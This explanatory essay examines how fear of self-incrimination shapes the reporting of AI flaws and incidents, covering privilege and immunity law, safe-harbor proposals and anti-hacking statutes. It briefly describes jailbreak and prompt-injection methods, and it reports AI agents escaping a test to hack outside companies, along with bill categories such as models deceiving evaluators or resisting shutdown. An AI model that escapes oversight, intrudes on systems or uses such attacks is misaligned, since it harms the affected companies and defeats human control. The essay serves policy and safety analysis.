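# Fear of self-incrimination and the reporting of AI misuse, flaws and incidents

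## What a report can admit, and when the law protects the person who makes it

People who report problems with artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to describe something they did themselves. A researcher usually finds a flaw, meaning any weakness in an AI system that could cause harm, by making the system misbehave. An employee who knows why a model did damage may have helped to release it. Such reports carry a risk of self-incrimination, which means that the reporter supplies evidence someone else can use to punish her. Criminal law has long dealt with this risk in two ways. It gives people a privilege against self-incrimination, which is a right not to be compelled to give evidence that could convict them, and it sometimes offers immunity, which protects them from prosecution or from the use of what they say. Both developed for witnesses and suspects whom the state was forcing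 to talk. Neither is well suited to most people who report AI flaws, because they are volunteers and the penalties they worry about include a closed account and a lawsuit.

Suppose an independent tester gets a company's chatbot to write working malicious software by breaking a request it would refuse into a series of innocent-looking ones. She has found a jailbreak, an input that gets an AI model to do what its developer tried to prevent, and she reports it to the company. To reproduce the fault, the engineers need to know which account she used, what she typed and in what order, and how the model responded, but all of these details are also evidence against her.

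The clearest admission in a researcher's report is a breach of contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains how the breach occurs. A company's usage policy lists the outputs that users may not seek. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, the contract a user accepts to use the system, and the company can then close the account or go to court. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, consists largely of seeking the forbidden outputs. In March 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all restricted such research, according to a companion post that the Knight First Amendment Institute published. For a working researcher, losing the account may be a worse threat than going to court, since her other projects may depend on it.

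Her report may also admit other things, depending on what she did and what the model produced. If her prompts got past a technical barrier, she may have described gaining unauthorized access to a computer, which US anti-hacking law punishes, or bypassing a digital lock, which copyright law restricts. If the output had been a sexual image of a child, having the copy on her laptop could be a crime, even though she made it as a test.

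The company can close the tester's account or sue her. A prosecutor can charge her even if the company doesn't object to what she did, and a third party, such as a person whose private data the model disclosed to her, may also have a claim against her. The company can waive only its own claims. Longpre and colleagues ask developers for a safe harbor, here a promise not to punish testing that meets stated conditions, but their proposal would not cover research that is already illegal. So the most serious admissions in the tester's email can still put her at legal risk even when the company is glad to have it.

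Some researchers respond by holding back. In informal discussions summarized by Longpre and colleagues, people who test AI models described sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts and choosing milder attacks to study. The summary is good evidence that this happens, but it gives no counts, so it is poor evidence of how common it is.

### Four kinds of reporter

The tester is in a better position than most people who might report, because she can point to her purpose. Her work may count as good-faith research, which means testing that aims to find and fix flaws and is designed to avoid harm. Longpre and colleagues adapt this definition from a 2022 US Justice Department policy on computer security, extending it to cover any unwanted behavior of an AI model.

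A user has no such purpose. He might have been using a chatbot to write fraudulent messages when it offered him a real bank customer's details. The company badly needs to know this, but he can hardly explain how he found out without confessing to attempted fraud. Good-faith protections do not cover him, and he would gain no professional reputation by coming forward.

An employee of an AI company may know about an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, because she took part in the decisions that led to it. For example, she may have switched off a filter to meet a release date. Her report can admit negligence or worse, and reporting outside the company may also breach her duty of confidentiality. Her employer can also dismiss her, a penalty the tester and the user don't face.

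Finally, the developer is the company that builds the model. When it reports an incident to a regulator, it admits that its product caused harm, and it may face a fine and lawsuits from the victims. A company knows only what its staff know, so its report is also a report about them. The company may decide that reporting the incident will hurt it less than concealing it, while an engineer whose actions the report describes at length would much rather have nothing written down.

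### What the privilege covers

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution provides that nobody may be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself." The US Supreme Court wrote in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) that "Volunteered statements of any kind are not barred by the Fifth Amendment," and that the police need not stop a person who telephones to confess. An unprompted email to an AI company is legally much closer to that telephone call than to an interrogation, and if the tester's email reaches a prosecutor, the privilege will not keep it out of court. The Constitution would have protected her if she had kept the jailbreak to herself, which is awkward for anyone who wants the flaw reported and fixed.

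A general duty to be truthful also doesn't make an answer compelled. In *Minnesota v. Murphy* (1984), a man on probation had to answer his probation officer truthfully, and he made statements that prosecutors wanted to use at his trial for another crime. The U.S. Supreme Court treated him as an ordinary witness, who has to claim the privilege to be protected by it. Taxpayers are in the same position. Justia's *The Power to Compel Testimony and Disclosure*, a commentary on the case law, describes *Garner v. United States* (1976), in which a man lost the privilege's protection because he put incriminating information on his tax returns instead of claiming the privilege there. Someone who consults a lawyer only after filling in a mandatory incident form is probably too late to claim the privilege for what they wrote.

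As a corporation, the developer cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. Randy Braswell had bought and sold equipment, land and timber under his own name for fifteen years before he incorporated the business in 1980. His wife and mother sat on the board but had no say in the business. When a grand jury demanded the companies' books, he objected that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his objection by five votes to four in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). It held that corporations have no privilege, however small they are, and that the person who keeps their records holds them as the corporation's agent. If Braswell had never incorporated, he could have tried to show that producing the papers amounted to testimony against himself. The Court did bar prosecutors from using against him the fact that he had personally delivered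 the records.

Limited liability companies are in the same position, according to a district court ruling described in a Justice Department (2019) brief. The chat logs, test results and internal incident files of nearly every commercial AI developer are therefore open to a valid subpoena, even when they incriminate the engineer who has to collect them. A hobbyist who publishes a model under her own name has more protection than a one-person startup doing identical work. An employee keeps her own privilege when questioned about her own conduct, because the rule in Braswell's case concerned company papers. If she has left the company and taken papers with her, the law is unsettled; *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025) describes a split among the federal appeals courts.

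### Laws that compel a report

A legislature may require people to report instead of relying on volunteers. Because those reports are compelled, the privilege against self-incrimination becomes relevant for individuals. Whether it excuses them from reporting depends largely on the law's purpose and on whom it singles out.

In *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a bootlegger who filed no income tax return because it would have revealed his trade. He could have objected to particular questions on the form, but he could not refuse to file one. The Court reached a different result in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), which concerned a federal tax on people who took bets. Congress had required them to pay $50 a year and register with the tax authorities, and tax offices gave lists of those who paid to any state prosecutor who asked. Almost every state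 outlawed gambling. The Court reversed the conviction of a Connecticut man who had neither registered nor paid. It reasoned that registration created "real and appreciable" hazards for a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities," and held that his claim of the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defense.

The government had argued in earlier cases that a gambler who objected to the form could stop gambling. The Court no longer accepted this argument, because the privilege protects "the guilty and imprudent as well as the innocent and foresighted." A jailbreaker could give the same reply if the state told her that nobody had made her break the rules.

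In *California v. Byers* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California law that required any driver in an accident that damaged property to stop and give a name and address. The driver in the case had left the scene of a collision. Both sides agreed that his illegal overtaking had caused it, so he had reason to fear prosecution. Four justices stressed that the law applied to all drivers, that most accidents involve no crime, and that the law's purpose was to settle civil claims. Justice Harlan supplied the fifth vote on different grounds. He accepted that the risk of incrimination was real, but thought that the state's noncriminal purpose, its need for drivers to identify themselves and the small amount of information it demanded outweighed that risk. No single line of reasoning had five votes, so the commentary on Justia judges that the Court "has yet to settle on an ascertainable standard."

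A rule that required everyone who operates an AI system to report serious accidents, to prevent more of them, would resemble the California law. It would be on even firmer legal ground if it covered only companies, which have no privilege against self-incrimination. A rule that required people who jailbreak models to register with an agency that shares its files with prosecutors would closely resemble the gambling tax if jailbreaking were widely criminal, which it is not. A form that required an individual to describe exactly what he was doing when the model went wrong would fall between the two. The California law required the driver to give only his name and address, but an incident report limited to those details would be useless.

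A legislature can get round this by forbidding prosecutors to use the answers. California already had such a restriction for the fuller reports that drivers must file when someone is hurt or killed. In *Marchetti* the government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to add one to the gambling tax. The justices found the idea attractive in principle but refused, because Congress had plainly meant prosecutors to have the information. Whoever drafts a reporting duty for AI should therefore write the protection into the statute, since a court may not supply it.

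European law reaches similar results but gives individuals a somewhat wider right. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Consob* (2021), the Italian securities regulator had fined a man €300,000 for insider trading and a further €50,000 for refusing to answer its questions. The court held that regulators may not penalize an individual for withholding answers that could establish his liability for a crime, or for an administrative offense whose penalties are criminal in nature. The right covers plain facts as well as admissions, if the prosecution could later use them, but he must still attend the hearing. Companies have a narrower right. In competition cases they must hand over facts and documents, even damaging ones, though nobody may force them to admit the infringement. The court drew on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction includes the United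 Kingdom. In both Europe and America, the right only lets people refuse to answer, so it does not protect a tester who volunteers her story.

### Two kinds of immunity

When a witness claims the privilege, the government can still get the testimony if it removes the danger of self-incrimination. A British law of 1710 let the loser of an illegal game sue the winner, required the winner to answer, and freed him from further punishment once he had answered and returned the money. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that such laws exist because many offenses are of a kind that only the people implicated can describe. Much misuse of AI seems to be of that kind, because chatbot conversations, unlike social media posts, are not public. The company may hold a log of a conversation, but somebody has to know which log to open.

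American law distinguishes two forms of immunity. Transactional immunity means that the state can never prosecute the witness for the offense she describes, whatever other evidence it finds. Use immunity means that the state may not use her testimony, or any evidence derived from it, but may still prosecute her with evidence from elsewhere. Since 1970 the general federal statute has offered only use immunity. The witnesses in *Kastigar* refused to testify before a grand jury on those terms and were held in contempt. They argued that only transactional immunity could replace the privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the privilege had never stopped the government from convicting a silent person by other means. But it required prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source.

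Suppose the tester testifies under use immunity that a model produced illegal images for her. Prosecutors may not use her testimony against her, or a laptop they found only because she mentioned it. If the company had already sent its logs to the police, prosecutors may still charge her based on those logs. Transactional immunity would prevent that charge. Justices Douglas and Marshall dissented because they thought nobody could enforce a ban on use in practice. Their worry is reasonable, because investigators know where a lead came from and the witness generally does not.

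Neither form of immunity is automatic. Under the federal statute, Justice Department officials decide whether to seek an immunity order, and according to the commentary on Justia, courts will not treat a witness as immune when the government has not gone through the procedure. Emailing a company does not start that procedure. The statute also applies only to criminal cases, so it does not stop the company from closing the account and suing, and it does not help an employee who loses her job.

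### When reporting is worth the risk

A simple decision rule shows how these protections could change a reporter's mind. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let L be the penalty the tester would suffer, p the chance that she suffers it even if she says nothing, because her conduct comes to light anyway, and q the chance that she suffers it after reporting. Let b be what reporting is worth to her in credit, reward money or a clear conscience. Silence costs her pL on average. Reporting costs her qL and brings her b. She comes out ahead by reporting if b − qL is greater than −pL, which is the same as

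b > (q − p)L.

Suppose someone faces a $50,000 penalty, with a 2% chance of discovery if she stays silent and a 10% chance of punishment if she reports, and would gain $1,000 from reporting. Reporting raises her risk by eight percentage points, which adds $4,000 to her expected penalty. That is more than the $1,000 benefit, so she stays silent. The table shows the result of changing one number at a time.

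| Change | Value of reporting to her | Added expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $4,000 | Silent |
| Legal protection cuts q to 3% | $1,000 | $500 | Reports |
| A reward raises b to $5,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | Reports |
| Silence carries a $200,000 fine | $1,000 + $4,000 of expected fine avoided | $4,000 | Reports |

The fine adds only $4,000 to her expected cost of staying silent, because she would pay it only if someone found out, which happens 2% of the time. In this example, any fine below $150,000 would leave her silent. If the chance of discovery were 0.5%, even the $200,000 fine would be too small, since it would add just $1,000 to the expected cost of silence while the added risk from reporting rose to $4,750. A duty to report is weakest where the conduct is hardest to detect, and a private conversation with a model can be very hard to detect. Protection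 also has to be strong enough to change her decision. Here q has to fall below 4%, so a promise that cut it from 10% to 6% would lower her risk but still not lead her to report.

The same formula covers both kinds of immunity if L stands for a criminal penalty. Perfect use immunity would make q equal to p, because the report would add nothing to the evidence against her, so any benefit would be enough for her to report. If investigators can quietly follow up what she told them, q stays somewhere above p. Transactional immunity would bring q down to zero. The right-hand side would then be −$1,000, and she would report even at some cost, since reporting would also remove the risk she already faced.

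The rule assumes she considers only her average loss, but a person whom a $50,000 penalty would ruin will demand more than the formula suggests. The rule also depends on what she believes. If she cannot tell whether a company's promise covers her, her estimate of q may stay at 10% even if the company has never sued a tester and never would.

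## Three views: protect reporters, remove other obstacles, or compel reports

People who want more reports about AI flaws and incidents disagree about what holds those reports back. Some blame fear of legal consequences and want companies or governments to promise not to punish good-faith reporters. Others think people stay silent mostly for ordinary reasons, such as having nowhere to send a report. Supporters of strong liability worry mainly about the companies that build AI systems, and would force them to report while keeping them liable for harm.

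### Protect people who report in good faith

Outsiders find flaws that the company behind an AI system has missed. Longpre and colleagues list many examples from publicly released models. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing to a model in languages it had seen little of in training. Others used the developer's own interface to retrain a model and remove its safeguards, with methods the developer could not detect. Longpre and colleagues doubt that any company's safety team can be large or varied enough to represent its users around the world. They also see a conflict of interest, because a company that picks its own testers can pick friendly ones.

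A legal threat can silence these outsiders even if nobody carries it out. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that if they deliberately infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." It also repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its system had what he called a visual plagiarism problem. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection have also suspended accounts during public-interest research. They say many researchers watch what happens to the first people who try something and limit their own work to match, so one suspension can affect people the company has never heard of. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), developers have targeted AI researchers over their work, and some researchers were told to redact parts of their findings.

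In the decision rule b > (q − p)L, a binding promise not to punish good-faith reporters lowers q, the chance of punishment after reporting, and especially the tester's own estimate of it. A company that rarely punishes such reporters gives up little by making this promise. If the promise also covers the tester's account, it removes the most likely penalty from L.

Terms of service also deter well-meaning researchers more than criminals, who ignore them. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) use this point in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to Congress, to answer the objection that more testing brings more danger. They argue that foreign adversaries will look for flaws anyway, and that without testing Americans would not know the flaws exist. In response to those who point to the large published literature on jailbreaks, they say that much of it comes from laboratories with direct connections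 to the companies, while thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a co-author of the proposal added that these researchers worry about their chances of a job at those companies. A safe harbor would do little about that worry, because a company that promises not to sue researchers can still refuse to hire them.

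More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the March 2024 open letter asking for these protections. The Hacking Policy Council, which works on security research law, wants governments to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming," as Longpre and colleagues note. HackerOne (2026), which runs programs in which businesses invite outsiders to find flaws, published a standard promise for its customers to adopt. "AI testing breaks down when expectations are unclear," said Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer. HackerOne has a commercial interest because it earns money from this testing, but Cohen's legal point doesn't depend on that interest. She said that the Justice Department's 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security researchers "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good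 faith’ AI research*).

HackerOne relies on companies to act voluntarily, while Klyman and colleagues want Congress to legislate because several companies told them they would not change until the government required it.

Much of the evidence comes from publications with authors in common, including the 2024 paper, the memo to Congress and Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. Longpre and colleagues also concede that their discussions left out researchers already deterred by the risk, which may have led them to understate the fear.

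The case for protection would weaken if companies that adopted a promise received no more reports afterward than similar companies without one. HackerOne's customers can display a banner when they adopt its terms, so a researcher with access to report counts could make that comparison. The case would also weaken if testers who knew a promise covered them still kept their findings to themselves.

### Remove the other obstacles first

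A person has to know where to send a report before the legal risk of sending it matters. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 96 (36%) gave outsiders no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Even companies that have a channel often don't accept reports of jailbreaks. Policies accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) 90% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations (falsehoods a model presents as fact).

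*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations. Many researchers who study AI flaws did not know about existing reporting channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Someone who found a flaw that affected several companies' models had to fill in a form for each company, because there was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

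They observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear explains most failures to report. Someone afraid of incriminating herself would be unlikely to publish the evidence there, although a pseudonym would lower the risk. People who post jailbreaks publicly but don't send them to the company seem to lack a convenient channel or a reason to use it.

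The danger of prosecution may also be small. The Justice Department's 2022 policy makes criminal charges against good-faith security researchers unlikely, though it is unclear whether the policy covers some AI research. Longpre and colleagues themselves described OpenAI's enforcement of its usage policy in 2024 as "often lax." Neither fact shows how many prosecutions or lawsuits there have been, so for now it is only a reasonable guess that they are rare.

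Companies and individuals also face other barriers to reporting. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, lists fear of legal consequences alongside lack of trust, inaccessible platforms, low awareness and missing training. It also notes that a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, finds AI incidents by scanning the news, which misses whatever companies keep private for commercial reasons. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two incident databases that take submissions and finds that both rely on volunteers and offer no rewards for reporting.

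The decision rule as it stands leaves out the trouble of reporting. Let c be the value of the time and effort it takes. The tester then reports if

b − c > (q − p)L.

Removing obstacles lowers c, and paying rewards raises b. If reporting is worth $1,000 to her but finding and filling in the right form costs her $1,200 of working time, the left-hand side is −$200. She would not report even with perfect use immunity, which makes the right-hand side zero. A form that took an hour might persuade her to report if she had little to fear.

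Fear of losing an account doesn't fit neatly into this argument. People who play down the danger of prosecution often name it as a more realistic worry, but losing an account is still a penalty, so it belongs in L. Only the company can remove that penalty.

Hardly anyone sees better reporting channels as a rival to legal protection. The paper by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, which shares several authors with the 2024 safe-harbor paper, still calls safe harbors essential. Better channels and legal protection also overlap in practice. When a company puts jailbreaks outside the scope of its program, a tester who finds one usually gets no reward and may not be covered by the company's promise not to sue. The disagreement is mostly about what to do first and how much immunity would add once the channels worked.

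Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a single form with six required fields that can send one report to many recipients, but they have not yet measured whether it increases reporting. If companies opened easy, well-paid channels and testers still held back until they were promised legal protection, that would count against removing other obstacles first. Anonymous channels could provide another test, because they take about as much effort to use as ordinary ones but greatly reduce the legal risk. If far more serious reports came in anonymously, that would suggest that fear of legal consequences matters, though part of the difference might come from people protecting their reputations.

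### Compel reports and keep liability

Protecting a tester does the public little harm, because she didn't build the system. Protecting the developer could leave people harmed by the system without compensation and weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the harm. Many supporters of AI liability worry more about that weaker incentive than about a shortage of reports. On September 15, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make the creators of the technology "liable for what they build and generate." He was responding to AI companies that had asked for liability shields and antitrust waivers, according to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026).

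Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would have courts treat the most advanced AI development like keeping wild animals. Under this rule, known as strict liability, a developer would pay for the damage however careful it had been. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, he also proposed punitive damages based on the size of the risk a company had created, so that even a small incident could be extremely expensive. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* supports a similar rule on the practical ground that judges and juries would not have to work out from cutting-edge research what counts as reasonable care.

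Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, goes further and proposes a new crime of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system, with a defense for companies that prove they took reasonable precautions. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on larger companies, but he thinks private settlements leave out public condemnation. He welcomes better reporting rules but writes that they "cannot mark conduct as wrongful."

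Immunity also gives dishonest people an excuse. If the police caught a user writing scam messages with a chatbot, he could say he was testing its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part of promising not to suspend accounts is telling researchers from malicious users. Under their proposal, protection would depend on what the person did, judged afterward, so a fraudster who had followed none of the rules would get no protection. That works well for someone who reported a flaw promptly and harmed nobody, but less well for someone who used a jailbreak for months and reported it the week he expected to be caught.

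If the law requires reports and punishes silence, immunity may be unnecessary. Audits, inspections and subpoenas can raise p, the chance that a hidden incident comes to light. In the earlier example, the reporter stayed silent when p was 2%. Raising p to 9% would cut the expected penalty added by reporting from $4,000 to $500. That is less than the $1,000 benefit of reporting, so the reporter would come forward even without a fine for silence.

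Stronger liability gives each voluntary reporter more reason to hide. In the original example, doubling L to $100,000 raises the expected penalty added by reporting from $4,000 to $8,000. People who want both strong liability and plentiful reports therefore need a good way to detect failures to report. Slabe's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests that they don't have one yet. He cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the attack. Anthropic found three earlier intrusions by its own models only when that attack prompted it to look.

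Liability also depends on evidence that the companies hold. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that under current law, courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Victims would then have to show negligence in how a company tested, released or monitored its model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes liability hard to establish. Anat Lior of Drexel University was more optimistic in the Axios article, saying that a court that sees a driverless car run a red light can infer fault without examining the software.

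Dattani (2026), writing with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, objects that courts are slow, that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, and that few produce an expert investigation of what went wrong. If so, liability may compensate some victims while other developers learn very little.

The case for compelling reports would weaken if companies under a strict duty filed late, vague reports written by lawyers, while companies with some protection described their mistakes in useful detail. It would weaken further if developers responded by monitoring less, since they can't report what they haven't noticed. And if higher expected damages didn't lead companies to test more before release, there would be less reason to accept fewer reports in order to preserve liability.

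### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), shows how far compulsion and protection can be combined. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9477 on June 25, 2026. The Secretary of Commerce would designate the models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report within 7 days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that an event listed in the bill has occurred. The Secretary would have to set a faster schedule for cases with an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

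Much of the list concerns danger before any harm has happened. It includes attempts by a model to escape human oversight, deceive its evaluators or resist shutdown, and the theft of a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work. It also includes capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unprompted evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research. A developer would have to report a near miss if luck, rather than its own safeguards, prevented the harm. The Secretary could add categories.

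Behavior that a test was designed to provoke would be exempt, as long as customers were not using the model and the behavior did not suggest that it would act the same way in customer use. The exemption probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the test was not meant to make the models break into other companies. But the 7 days to report would have started only when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, which took nearly a week, according to the Tech Policy Press article. A developer that monitored its models poorly would have more time to report, and in some cases would never have to.

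A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so the penalty for 30 days could reach $60 million. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary would have to offer the company a hearing and consider its culpability and any good-faith effort to comply.

In return, nobody could use the report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Victims could not obtain the report through a lawsuit, and it would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty, but they could act on it to prevent a danger to the public. Someone could still prove the developer liable with information obtained independently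 of the report. This protection is close to use immunity. However, the bill does not specify who must prove that the evidence was independent, whereas the Supreme Court put that burden on prosecutors when it approved use immunity for witnesses.

The bill's protection covers only the developer that files the report, not a jailbreaker or an engineer whose mistake the report describes. Yet each report must name any known or suspected "threat actor," and the Secretary may share it with law enforcement agencies. A tester who sent her findings to a company could therefore appear in the company's federal report without being protected herself.

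Supporters of mandatory reporting stress the government's need for information. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, a press release from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said the act would give the government a reliable view of dangerous capabilities without dictating how companies innovate. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, also backed the act. A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would set a 72-hour deadline for reports. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on that bill, three of the four conditions that trigger a report do not require harm to have occurred.

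Neither bill is law. LegiScan's July record of the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The executive branch moved faster, with a White House task force telling developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

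### Where the three views divide

The size of the legal risk depends partly on how often companies close testers' accounts, sue them or give their names to prosecutors, and on which laws would apply. If companies almost never do these things and hardly any laws apply, they would give up very little by offering a legal safe harbor, but it would also remove very little danger.

Protecting reporters might bring in more reports even if prosecutions are rare, because people act on the risk they perceive. Counting prosecutions therefore cannot show whether fear reduces reporting. That requires evidence about what people did after finding a flaw and why, ideally including people who never reported it. Fear may also affect testers, users and employees differently.

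Any increase in reporting from legal protection has to be weighed against any reduction in the care companies take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 100 incidents a year under full liability and reports 20 of them. With immunity it reports 60, but companies take less care and incidents rise to 120. Immunity therefore produces 40 more reports and 20 more incidents, so it is worthwhile only if each extra report prevents, on average, more than half an incident. Supporters of liability would expect a larger rise in incidents, while supporters of protection would expect each report to prevent more of them. This tradeoff hardly arises for testers, because the care that prevents incidents is mostly taken by developers. It is the central issue for developers, and the experience of aviation, where regulators have long given up some punishment in exchange for reports, is more useful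 evidence than either side's intuition.

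## How much legal risk AI testers run under anti-hacking and copyright law

In the United States, the main legal risk to the tester who got a chatbot to write malicious software would come from two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Congress passed both laws long before anyone could jailbreak a chatbot by talking to it. How they apply depends on what the tester did, and the simplest kind of jailbreak carries less risk than the wording of the laws suggests.

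### What counts as unauthorized access

A person commits the CFAA's broadest offense if she intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization," or exceeds her authorized access, and thereby obtains information. The law covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Someone who logs in with a stolen password acts without authorization, because she has no right to use the system. Someone exceeds authorized access, as the statute defines it, if she has a right to use the computer but uses that access to get or change information she is not entitled to get or change.

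A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for private financial gain, which could matter to a tester who hopes for a reward. Victims can also sue, usually if they can show they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating the intrusion counts toward that total, so a company could reach it by having a few engineers investigate for a week.

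For years, prosecutors argued that people exceeded their authorized access to a computer whenever they broke the rules for using it. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. He used his own valid login, though his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that liability depends on a "gates-up-or-down inquiry": a person either can or cannot enter a computer system or a particular area within it. Van Buren could enter the database, and his bad motive didn't change that. Barrett noted that on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be a criminal.

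This helps AI testers, because a usage policy that forbids certain outputs looks much like the police department's rule about searches. But in a footnote the majority declined to decide whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can, so a company could still argue that its terms of service closed it. A federal judge had already rejected a similar argument in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), where academics wanted to create fake profiles on hiring websites to test them for discrimination, which the sites' terms prohibited. The judge ruled that breaking those terms would not violate the CFAA, but his ruling doesn't bind other courts.

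A company can also withdraw permission it once gave. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a startup collected data from Facebook with its users' consent and carried on after Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop. A federal appeals court held that the startup was acting without authorization from then on, though breaching Facebook's terms alone would not have been enough. For a tester, a letter addressed to her by the company's lawyers may therefore change her legal position more than the terms she accepted at sign-up.

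### Whether a jailbreak opens a closed gate

Courts developed these rules for databases and websites, where the owner decides who may see which records. A chatbot is different because it composes much of what it shows the user. The tester had a valid account, and the company invited her to type whatever she liked. The model wrote the malicious software in reply to her, rather than retrieving it from a part of the computer closed to her. A model's refusals also make poor gates, since it may refuse a request and then grant the same request, reworded, a minute later. On this view, she got an open system to give a bad answer, which may breach her contract but isn't hacking.

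A company would answer that its safeguards are part of the system's code and exist to control what information each user can obtain. This argument is stronger if a separate program screens the model's output and the tester disguises the output to get it past. She would then have defeated a technical barrier, which is closer to the kind of gate the Supreme Court described. Still, the barrier's purpose would have been to stop the product from producing something harmful, not to guard stored information. *Van Buren* doesn't settle this, because nobody in that case had bypassed a barrier.

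The risk rises when the tester reaches information that already exists. Many companies give their chatbots hidden instructions, and a tester who gets the model to reveal them has obtained stored text that the company meant to keep private. Prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend, is riskier. Suppose an online shop connects a chatbot to its order records, and a tester's message makes it show her another customer's address. The shop clearly did not allow her to see that record, and a prosecutor could describe the chatbot as the tool she used to open it. The offense requires intentional access, so she could defend herself by showing that she had not expected a real address to appear, but that defense would weaken quickly if she then collected fifty more.

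Testing an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email or editing files, carries another legal risk. The CFAA also punishes anyone who knowingly sends a command and so intentionally damages a computer without authorization. If a tester hid an instruction in a web page and a stranger's agent read it and deleted the stranger's files, a prosecutor using this provision would not have to prove unauthorized access. Testers can avoid most of this risk by running the attack on their own accounts with invented data, although some flaws appear only in a live system.

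### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against people doing good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to make that kind of device or service, or the people who use it, safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify, even if they call themselves a researcher. Longpre and colleagues later adapted this definition for AI.

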